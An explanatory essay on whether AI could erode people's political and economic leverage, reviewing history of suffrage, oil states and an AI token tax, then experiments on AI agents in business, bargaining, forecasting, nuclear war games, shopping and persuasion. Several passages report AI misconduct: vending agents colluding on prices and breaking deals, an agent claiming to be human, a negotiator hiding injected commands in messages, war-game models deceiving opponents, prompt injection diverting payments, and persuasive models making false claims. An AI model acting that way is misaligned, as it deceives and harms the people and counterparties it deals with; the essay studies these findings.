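Von Knebel reviews research suggesting that leaders found it easier to raise large armies if they also extended political rights, and that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Onorato and colleagues cite work by Scheve and Stasavage linking the mass wars of the 20th century to more progressive taxes, which take a larger share from richer people. Other researchers found that the richest people's share of income dropped sharply in the countries that fought. A natural explanation is that families who had sent their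 sons to war could insist that the rich pay for it.

But the dates fit the theory only loosely. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813, at least on paper, but until 1918 it still weighted votes in its own elections by how much tax people paid. Russia introduced it in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. France gave all men the vote in 1848 but let some of them avoid service until 1905. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when no government was thinking of conscripting them. Military need may have helped people win the vote, but it wasn't necessary and didn't work quickly.

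Cases where states stopped needing conscripts are a better test for AI. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither then took the vote from the people it had stopped drafting. Top income tax rates in both countries fell steeply in the 1980s, as the theory predicts, though governments had many other reasons to cut them. Ordinary people may therefore have lost some redistribution along with their military value, but they have kept their political rights for half a century. However, both governments still needed them as workers and taxpayers.

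### Fear of revolution

Governments may also share power because they fear revolution. In 1831, the British prime minister Earl Grey said the principle of his plan to widen the vote was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

It is hard to tell whether such fear mattered in general, because whatever causes riots in a country may also cause reform there. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoided this problem by counting revolutionary events in other countries, giving more weight to countries that were closer geographically or in language. A revolution in a neighboring country can alarm a government even though its own politics did not cause the revolution. They used this measure to study two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, looking at both the share of potential voters who could vote and the chance of a reform in any given year.

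In an earlier version of their paper, Aidt and Jensen concluded that the threat of revolution was a major cause of wider voting rights, even after they allowed for income, education, urban growth and other influences. They also found some evidence that war led to reform, and little support for the idea that countries become democratic simply because they modernise. *Workers of the world, unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014), the published version, describes the evidence a little more cautiously as consistent with the theory. The main weakness of this evidence is that foreign revolutions spread ideas as well as fear, so a government might have extended the vote because its own reformers were encouraged or because some ministers had changed their minds.

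Their reasoning starts from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The rich could head off a revolt by promising benefits, but nobody would trust them to keep paying once the danger had passed. The vote is a more believable promise because it is hard to take back. In Aidt and Jensen's version, the rich extend the vote when

q > 1 − (D / A) × (1 − b(1 − p)) / (1 − b)

Here q is their estimate of the chance of revolution this year, and p is the chance in an ordinary year. A is their income if they keep power, D is their income under democracy, and b is how much they value next year's income compared with this year's. A revolution would leave them with nothing.

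Suppose b is 0.9 and p is 1%. If democracy would cost the rich 30% of their income, they accept it only when they think this year's risk, q, is above 24%. If it would cost them 10%, a risk of 2% is enough. Machines that could put down any revolt would keep q near zero, and then the rich would never accept democracy, however little it cost them.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of being overthrown was the main force behind democracy, partly because countries with high gun ownership are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat. A government facing a crowd has to worry about the crowd's size and whether its own soldiers will shoot, and neither depends much on how many people own guns. Aidt and Jensen's evidence is more relevant, but it comes from one continent and from a period when most governments had yet to share power, so it is less useful for judging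 when a government would take the vote back.

### Garfinkel's valley

Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, combines these points and concludes that democracy will probably decline. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for only the last 200 or so. Other trends of that length have reversed, including the earlier spread of democracy in ancient Greece.

Garfinkel's explanation of those 200 years follows Acemoglu and Robinson. In a farming society the rich own land, which the poor could easily divide up, so the rich have reason to fear letting them vote. Factory owners have less to fear, because a car factory loses much of its value if it is split up, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gain from some of the things voters want, such as schools. Industrialization makes refusing democracy more dangerous for the rich, because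 workers live close together in cities, can stop production and serve in large armies.

Full automation would undo most of this, because the rich would no longer need other people as workers or soldiers. The rich would also have more to fear from voters, since a large class living on welfare payments might demand much more redistribution. On this view, democracy flourishes in the period between industrialisation and full automation.

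Garfinkel first gave an 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in 1,000 years, assuming that people still exist and govern themselves. After readers commented, he lowered it to 65% and called even that number mostly made up. A common rule of thumb gives a figure close to his original one. If we observe a trend at a random point in its life, it has a one in six chance of lasting at least another five times as long as it already has, so a 200-year-old trend like the spread of democracy has about an 83% chance of ending within 1,000 years. But the rule uses only a trend's age, so it gives the same result for vaccination, which is about as old, and provides no evidence about democracy in particular.

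Several objections concern which periods and countries to count. One reader pointed out that for most of human existence people lived in small bands, which are thought to have made decisions together and resisted would-be rulers. That would make autocracy the fad. Others replied that recent research finds many early societies were larger and more unequal than that. One could also count only industrial countries, where democracy has a much better record. Another reader noted that Garfinkel says long trends "often" reverse without counting how many do, and that some, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer than 200 years.

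A more substantial objection is that established democracies are hard to overthrow. Their parties, courts and armies get used to the rules, and those who might overturn them have a lot to lose. Garfinkel accepts this but doubts that habit could sustain democracy for centuries after the conditions that produced it had gone. Von Knebel cites a finding that only about one in five democracies that start to slide towards autocracy avoids breaking down. Established democracies may still be hard to overthrow because few of them start to slide.

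Democracies have also won a large share of their wars, and one study that von Knebel cites found that countries' income per person rises by about 20% after they become democratic. If these advantages lasted, autocracies would keep falling behind. Von Knebel expects AI to erode them, though this is a guess about technology that historical evidence can't confirm. The argument is that machines could do the inventing in either kind of state and could help a central government handle the amount of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners.

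Garfinkel mentions two ways in which automation might help democracy. If it made everyone much richer, the rich might mind redistribution less, which in Aidt and Jensen's formula would be like cutting the cost of democracy from 30% to 10%. Machines that counted votes and enforced court rulings could also make democratic rules very hard to break, although they could do the same for a dictator's rules. It would then matter enormously who controlled the government when the machines were installed, and we can't predict that from the long history of kings and emperors.

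### How AI differs from oil

A government living on AI revenue would have more reason than an oil state to govern competently. Oil stays in the ground until somebody pumps it, but AI companies have to keep building because a model that earns well this year may be worth little once a rival releases a better one. The government would have to protect research, investment and a supply of skilled people. That need wouldn't give it much reason to care about most citizens, since the skilled people could be few and, if AI research is automated too, perhaps none.

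Ownership of AI could also be wider than ownership of oil. In most countries the state owns the oil, and an oilfield can't be copied. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an AI model that its developer has published, and citizens could hold shares in AI companies directly or through a public fund. A government would then still have to deal with millions of owners. At present, though, shares in AI companies are very far from being that widely held.

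An oilfield can't move abroad, so a ruler can tax it heavily. Some political scientists think this is part of why oil suits autocracy. Where the rich can move their capital, voters can't tax it too heavily, so the rich fear democracy less. AI is somewhere in between. A data centre can't be moved once it is built, but its owner can send the software abroad in minutes and build the next data centre in another country. By this theory, mobile AI would make democracy more acceptable to the rich because it would make redistribution harder.

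For now, the profits from AI go mainly to companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s. Andersen and Ross's results suggest that the political effects of oil appeared when governments got the money. If AI followed the same pattern, the danger would grow as states came to depend on AI revenue, from taxes or from owning the companies. Companies rich enough to buy influence would be a different danger, which the oil studies barely cover.

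Drago and Laine point out that AI could also replace the workers, soldiers and officials an oil state still needs, so in this respect it looks worse than oil. Iran shows how much that could matter. The shah's enormous oil revenues had freed him from depending on taxpayers, but he still needed oil workers and soldiers. In 1978 the oil workers went on strike and cut off most exports. Soldiers began to desert, the army's leaders finally declared themselves neutral, and the regime fell.

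The historical record can't settle whether people would keep their rights if the state no longer needed them, because no country has yet lost all of its reasons to need people at once. Oil states still needed soldiers and police, and countries that gave up conscription still needed workers. The record does show that people can lose one source of leverage without losing their rights, and that losing leverage over revenue makes it harder to gain rights they never had.

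### A tax on AI use

Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before that happens. They propose a token tax, a percentage added to the price of using an AI model. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models process and companies charge for. The proposal's best feature is that the country where the customer uses the model would collect the tax, so countries with no AI companies or data centres would also get a share.

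The case for some new tax is strong, because most governments rely heavily on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital gets 40% of income, but less than 10% when capital gets 90%.

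The token tax would only partly fill this gap. Irwin and colleagues exempt AI that businesses buy for use in production, to avoid discouraging investment, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on the AI's work. They justify the tax partly as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but the exemption covers the uses that matter most for that goal. Taxing business use would fix this. It would also raise costs throughout the economy, which is why many economists prefer to tax only final consumption.

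A tax on AI use would probably be easier to enforce as a percentage of the bill than as a charge per token. AI companies could misreport how many tokens they had used, so Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to check. They would first test the count from outside, then fall back on a standard rate based on average use, and finally inspect the model's workings. But an AI company that owns its data centres would in effect be checking itself. A percentage tax wouldn't require anyone to count tokens. Tax offices already check invoices for sales taxes, and a higher rate of sales tax on AI services would have much the same effect. Neither tax would cover people who run a model on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

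The tax has a more awkward flaw as a defence against disempowerment, the shifted burden that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would make the state more dependent on AI revenue, and a later government could keep the tax and cut spending on people. Irwin and colleagues want legislators to pass such taxes early, while citizens still have influence, which is certainly better than passing them late but doesn't remove the problem.

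A tax on what people buy is at least safer than a royalty from a few companies, because it gives the government a reason to want many customers with money to spend. That reason would weaken as machines became the main customers, a stage Irwin and colleagues' proposal leaves out. It would also weaken if people's money came mostly from the state, because the government would then be taxing back part of what it paid out.

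## Experiments on strategic skill in business, bargaining, forecasting and war games

No government or company in history could do without human strategists, so history offers little evidence about what would happen if they were no longer needed. Experiments can test more directly whether people could still compete. The ideal experiment would put people and AI systems in the same position against the same opponents and compare their results. Human players are slow and expensive, so many researchers set AI systems against one another instead. Those experiments show how AI systems behave as rivals, but not whether a person would have done better.

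### Running a shop

In a test published in August 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, had three AI models each run a competing vending machine for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began coordinating prices after learning they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

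Rivals who agree on a minimum price can all earn more, and one who then undercuts the others can earn more still, so the tactic was shrewd in a narrow sense. But price fixing between competing firms is a crime in the United States, and a real owner might have lost far more in court than the machine earned. Ranking the models by their balances also compares them only with one another.

The contest grew out of Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent emails suppliers, researches products and sends a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year, includes suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and averages each model's score over five runs. Because language models play the suppliers, the opposition varies between runs, and luck can be mistaken for skill. *E-Commerce Bench*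 (2026) was designed to fix this with suppliers who bargain but have reproducible costs drawn from real data. *AutoVend* (2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tracks performance at each site, over time and as the business grows, because a final bank balance shows little about why an agent succeeded.

Real customers are a harder test, because they can look for an agent's weaknesses. In 2025 a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop lost money, and that Claude claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claude for the job. By December 2025 newer models and better tools had made the shop profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*,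 though people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems. The people manipulating it were mostly employees having fun, and a supplier with real money at stake would presumably try harder.

### Bargaining

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, the buyer knew how strong demand was and the seller didn't. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and, ignoring delay, captured 95.4% of the available gains. But they took almost three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the mathematical ideal. If a $100 gain shrinks by 10% each round, it is worth $81 by the third. Delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gains, depending on how impatient the two sides were. A model's maker predicted who gained at whose expense better than the model's general ability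 did, so a firm can't count on getting the best deals by buying the highest-ranked model.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a week-long classified market earlier in 2026, in which AI agents bought and sold real goods for the company's San Francisco employees. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the deals were worth just over $4,000, or a little over $20 each. In the tests that mixed models, sellers with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, earned $2.68 more per item than those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, yet the people with the weaker agent didn't clearly notice their disadvantage.

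*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and "Bayesian" programs, which update probabilities and calculate the best offer, in the same trading game. The Bayesian programs pushed hardest and often refused offers. People made concessions partly out of fairness, while the language models made cautious offers and accepted most of what they received. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises the result as similar total gains for groups of people and groups of language models, though people asked for more and were refused more often. These totals don't show who would do better if people bargained against language models, because an agent that accepts most offers may do well with others like it but badly against a hard bargainer.

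*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found clearer weaknesses in small models. People haggling over a price consistently settled at $230,000, the midpoint of the range acceptable to both sides. AI sellers often revealed the lowest price they would take, although they were instructed not to. AI buyers opened at $225,000, the seller's minimum. Opening low isn't obviously a mistake for a buyer, though *LLM Rationalis?* counts it as a failure too. One small model invented an outside offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

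*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, a competition run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then negotiated with each other about 120,000 times. All of the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results are better evidence about tactics than about what AI can do now. Friendly agents reached more deals than forceful ones but got less from each. The best all-round agent prepared at length in writing before it spoke. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked above 93% of its rivals in the value it claimed for itself.

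The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their positions, a trick that works only on machines. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4%. In another part of the competition, 259 people played 1,550 negotiations against the agents. Vaccaro and colleagues used those games to show that people and AI agents judge a negotiating partner in similar ways (a correlation of 0.54). They did not use the games to establish whether people or agents bargain better.

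### Forecasting

Strategists have to judge what is likely to happen, and the comparisons between AI and people are much better for forecasting. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, asks a team of 10 professional forecasters and many AI bots the same questions about future events, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026, Metaculus chose the 10 bots with the best results on other questions and compared them with the professionals on 99 shared questions.

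In the newest results, published on 1 December 2026, the professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes as far too small a gap to show that they were really better. The score depends on the logarithm of the probability a team gave to what happened. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between giving the true outcome 50.1% and giving it 50%, while a 20-point gap is roughly the difference between 61% and 50%.

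| Season | Bots' score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 (history) | −8.9 | No |
| Third quarter of 2024 (history) | −11.3 | Yes |

Professional forecasters had a wide lead over the bots as recently as mid-2025 and have almost none now. The best individuals are still ahead, but only four of the 10 professionals outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) points out that professionals use language models too, so the bots may be catching up with people who already have AI help.

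ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would do on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that has not been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair, and the institute had listed the same caveat.

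Another problem is that forecasters see the current market price on the market questions and can simply repeat it. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecaster median, had reliably beaten that price. A high rank on those questions may therefore reflect sensible use of other people's judgement. Metaculus's comparison is less affected by both weaknesses, and it also puts the two sides close to level.

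Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats the best people at traditional forecasting questions. Strategists, however, mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as how a rival will respond if their firm cuts its prices. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them, and in November 2026 the experts Alexander interviewed still thought AI was behind top superforecasters. The institute plans to use a strategy game, Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the effects. Human and AI forecasters also both do badly on questions about AI. In the summer of 2026, the best of them gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year.

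de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, adds that a bare probability is little help to somebody making a decision, who also needs to know why an event is likely and what would change it. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters and expects AI to be good at explaining this, because it can research in half an hour what would take a person a week.

### Nuclear crises

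In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude won eight of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. Time pressure seems to have mattered a great deal, since GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the change.

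All three models escalated readily. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. The mildest action taken was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

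The models were also good at deception. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time while the stakes were low, but regularly went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and struck on the 19th. Its opponent, Gemini, had noticed that GPT-5.2's actions didn't match its threats, and had predicted a conventional attack.

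These models look reckless compared with real leaders, who have not used a nuclear weapon since 1945. A fair comparison needs people in the same game, because nobody dies in a simulation and people may also take risks there that they would never take in office. Payne cites a 2024 experiment, now dated, in which Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded and couldn't adjust properly to different kinds of opponent. Failing to adjust is a strategic weakness. Greater aggression may or may not be one, since an aggressive player sometimes wins and sometimes starts a war that both sides lose. Payne also mentions research from 2021, before the current models existed, in which AI outplayed people at versions of Diplomacy,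 a board game of conquest, where players can't talk.

### Do people improve an AI's decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed the evidence up to mid-2023. According to MIT Sloan, it analysed 370 results from 106 experiments and found that teams of a person and an AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. A team should beat both partners if they have different strengths. Martech Zone gives the average difference as 0.23 standard deviations, which would put a typical team at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. It also wrongly describes the teams as worse than either partner alone. For example, a team that gets 85% of decisions right does worse than an AI that gets 90% right, but better than a person who gets 70% right.

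MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that the losses from combining people with AI came mainly in making decisions, and that the combination looked more promising for creative work. Teams of people and AI also did better at tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. These findings are bad news for human strategists, because strategy consists largely of decisions and people outperform AI at fewer tasks each year.

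Supervising an AI's yes-or-no decisions is hard because reversing some of them improves the results only if more than half of the reversals are right. If an AI gets 90 of 100 decisions right and its supervisor reverses 10 of the 100, correcting four of the 10 mistakes but spoiling six correct answers, the score falls to 88. Random reversals would have corrected only one mistake on average, so the supervisor did far better than chance but still made the results worse.

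People can improve on an AI's judgments without overruling it. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that gains are well documented when people and AI judge independently and a statistical rule combines their answers. If their errors are unrelated and average out to zero, a simple average beats the AI alone as long as the person's mean squared error is less than three times the AI's. A noticeably worse forecaster can therefore still help. This stops working if people consult the AI first, because they then tend to repeat its errors. Combining judgments also helps less when the added judges are weak. In the summer Metaculus tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, while the 10 best bots were almost level with them.

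*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* also argues that experiments should give people the feedback they need to learn when to trust an AI. That seems right for decisions with quick results, but a minister might wait 10 years to find out whether overruling the AI was wise.

Newer results are more encouraging, but they show only that AI helps people. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a 2025 contest in which a team with access to Claude got more done with a robot dog, and faster, than a team without it. Neither result shows that people help the AI, which is what matters for whether an organisation has a reason to keep them.

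### What a score leaves out

Benchmarks score the terms of a deal but not whether people will accept it and keep to it. Union members may accept a disappointing pay settlement because they elected the person who negotiated it, and reject a better one that a machine arranged. This legitimacy gives the union a reason to send a human even if the human doesn't improve the terms. An owner might also value a human manager who could be held responsible. When three vending agents agree on a minimum price, the simulation counts only the extra profit, but a court would want to know who was to blame.

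Private information could favour either humans or AI. Liang and Xu's buyer knew one secret number, while an experienced negotiator might know that the other firm's finance director is about to resign, or that its founder hates being rushed. Much of this is never written down, so an AI that works only from documents will miss it. But an AI with access to every email in a company may know many things that no single manager does.

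Long delays between a choice and its results are harder to build into an experiment. A vending agent finds out within days whether a price was too high, so running a vending business doesn't test how well it makes choices that take years to judge. METR's time horizons don't measure that either. A simulation could skip ahead 30 years, but its designers would have to guess how the world would respond, and the agent would be learning from those guesses.

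The most serious omission from these experiments may be opponents who study the AI. Anyone who can rent the same model can rehearse a negotiation against it thousands of times and keep whichever approach works best. Opponents can study a human negotiator's habits too, but they can't rehearse against an exact copy of that person. The hidden commands in the MIT competition and the cheap tungsten cubes suggest that a determined opponent might find many weaknesses, and a trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on them all. Owners could defend themselves by using private models or varying the instructions, but a benchmark score from before opponents adapted may still overstate how well a model would do after a year of real use.

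### When being worse at strategy costs people control

Employees whose authority comes from their skill are in the weakest position. A firm that finds a better and cheaper negotiator has little reason to keep the old one. Owners and elected leaders hold their authority for other reasons, so they could stay in charge even if they were much worse strategists than their AI, as long as it served them faithfully and they could dismiss it.

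People could still lose control if involving them became too expensive or too slow. Suppose a retailer's profit is 5% of sales. If waiting for the owner's approval costs 6% of sales and rivals approve everything automatically, the owner has to stop interfering or close the business. If the delay costs 1%, the owner can afford to keep interfering indefinitely, though the firm may grow more slowly than its rivals. In a missile attack, a commander might have to choose between approving the AI's plan unread and responding too late.

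They could also lose control by failing to notice that the AI was serving them badly. The right to dismiss a strategist is of little use to somebody who can't tell a good one from a bad one, and the employees in Project Deal didn't clearly notice a disadvantage of more than 10% on goods they had chosen to buy or sell themselves. An owner who loses even 2% of their wealth each year to better-advised rivals has about half of it left after 34 years, other things being equal. But those employees lost out to colleagues with a stronger model, not to machines acting for themselves. Someone in that position needs equally good AI and a trustworthy way to check its work, but doesn't need to become a better strategist.

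## Studies of AI as buyer, persuader and adviser

People who tell an AI agent to buy a lamp, or ask an assistant which candidate is more honest, keep their legal power over their money and votes but can still lose the choice of how to use them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, call an agent that shops for its owner a proxy consumer. They expect its purchases to differ from what the owner wants, because nobody can list all their wishes in advance, just as no contract can cover every eventuality. An agent told to buy "a good lamp" has to guess how bright the lamp should be and whether its owner would pay more for one that lasts.

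An agent that guesses badly buys its owner the wrong lamp. If many agents guess badly, prices may also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh rule out this second problem if each buyer is too small to affect the price and the agents' mistakes are independent and average to zero.

Suppose 1,000 people buy coffee each week, and half prefer dark roast and half light. If each person's AI agent independently has a 10% chance of buying the wrong one, about 50 people on each side get the other roast. Sales stay close to 500 each, so roasters can still tell what people like. If instead all the agents run on one model with a slight bias, a tenth of the people who like light roast might get dark while nobody gets the reverse. There are only half as many mistakes, but dark roast now outsells light by 550 to 450. Its price rises and roasters make more of it, so even people whose agents correctly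 bought dark roast pay more. If an update reversed the bias a month later, the errors would cancel over the two months, but prices would have been wrong in both.

Hadfield and Koh also expect benefits, because agents that can easily compare prices should make sellers compete harder. In a model by Dai and Koh, the agents' distorted choices can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. Agents look less promising for choices that depend on many traits. In a model by the economist Annie Liang, people send AI "clones" of themselves to find a match among an endless supply of other clones. Once enough traits matter, small errors in the clones leave people worse matched than if they had met just two others in person.

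### What AI shoppers pick

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models from 2025 to choose a product for a typical person. They randomly varied positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges to see which affected the choice.

In the statistical model they fitted, a product's chance of selection is proportional to e^U, where U is a score for its appeal. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row adds 1.224 to U, and the price subtracts 1.623 times its logarithm. A product in the top row can therefore cost

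e^(1.224 / 1.623) ≈ 2.1

times as much as it would in the bottom row and sell just as often. The figure is 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and position still mattered when they received a plain list instead of a web page. Badges also had large effects.

| Change to a product with a 10% chance of selection | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
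|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The shop controls the order of products and the badges, so it can steer much of what the agents buy. But shops steer people in the same ways, and Allouah and colleagues had no human comparison group, so their experiment doesn't show that agents are easier to steer than people.

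The study gives better evidence that agents' mistakes would be correlated. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it only about 25% of the time, and some brands of stapler never sold. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from preferring the bottom row to preferring the top. If millions of shoppers relied on one model, an update like that could ruin a seller whose product hadn't changed.

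Sellers can also adapt to the agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI rewrite one product's description without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's market share by 23.6 percentage points. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on which model did the shopping.

The agents sometimes failed to choose a product that was plainly the best. In 28.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 did not choose the product with a rating 0.1 higher, though the products were otherwise identical. Newer models generally made fewer such errors, so today's agents probably do better on these simple tests.

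### First offers and fake awards

Shops may use agents too. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. A customer benefited only if the order included everything they had asked for. When the market showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers, so delegation can work well.

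These agents did worse when they had more options, although a tireless shopper should benefit from them. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

Every model also strongly favoured the first offer, accepting it at least 60% of the time and seldom choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first acceptable offer is reasonable for a person with little time, but software can easily wait. If three different offers arrive in random order, an agent that always takes the first gets the best one only a third of the time. Sellers would then have more reason to reply quickly than to improve their offers.

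Some businesses in the simulation cheated by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, spreading false warnings about competitors or using prompt injection (hiding commands to the agent in ordinary text). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics, while prompt injection often made GPT-4o and two small models send every payment to the cheating business. Yet in some tests Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first offer every time. Fixing one weakness evidently doesn't fix the others, so a newer model needs testing on each of them.

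These markets sold imaginary goods, but Anthropic's Project Deal was an office market for employees' real belongings. The stronger model sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker one got $38 from the same buyer. The average price was $24.18 when a seller with the stronger model met a buyer with the weaker one, compared with $18.63 when both had the stronger model. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect, so owners couldn't make up for a weaker model that way.

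People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Twenty-eight of them had the stronger model in one run of the market and the weaker model in another. Of these, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 preferred the weaker model's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, but a group of 28 is too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction.

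After an interview of less than 10 minutes, one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but the agent had no information showing that he didn't need another one.

### Talking voters round

AI can misread what people want when it shops for them, and it can also change what they want by persuading them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average set-up, they moved 9.4 points towards the AI's side compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The estimate for the most persuasive set-up was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people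 who initially disagreed.

These points measure how much each person agrees, not the share of voters persuaded. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees and might vote as before. The effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift remained a month after people talked to GPT-4o, so a shift of 10 points would have shrunk to about four.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Giving them personal details about the participant added less than half a point, which is surprising given the worry about tailored propaganda. Training the models and selecting among their replies mattered more. Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised a small,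 freely available model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need the most advanced AI.

More persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on facts. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. A model told to make information up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An honest campaign might therefore do as well as a dishonest one if its chatbot could make as many claims and get them right.

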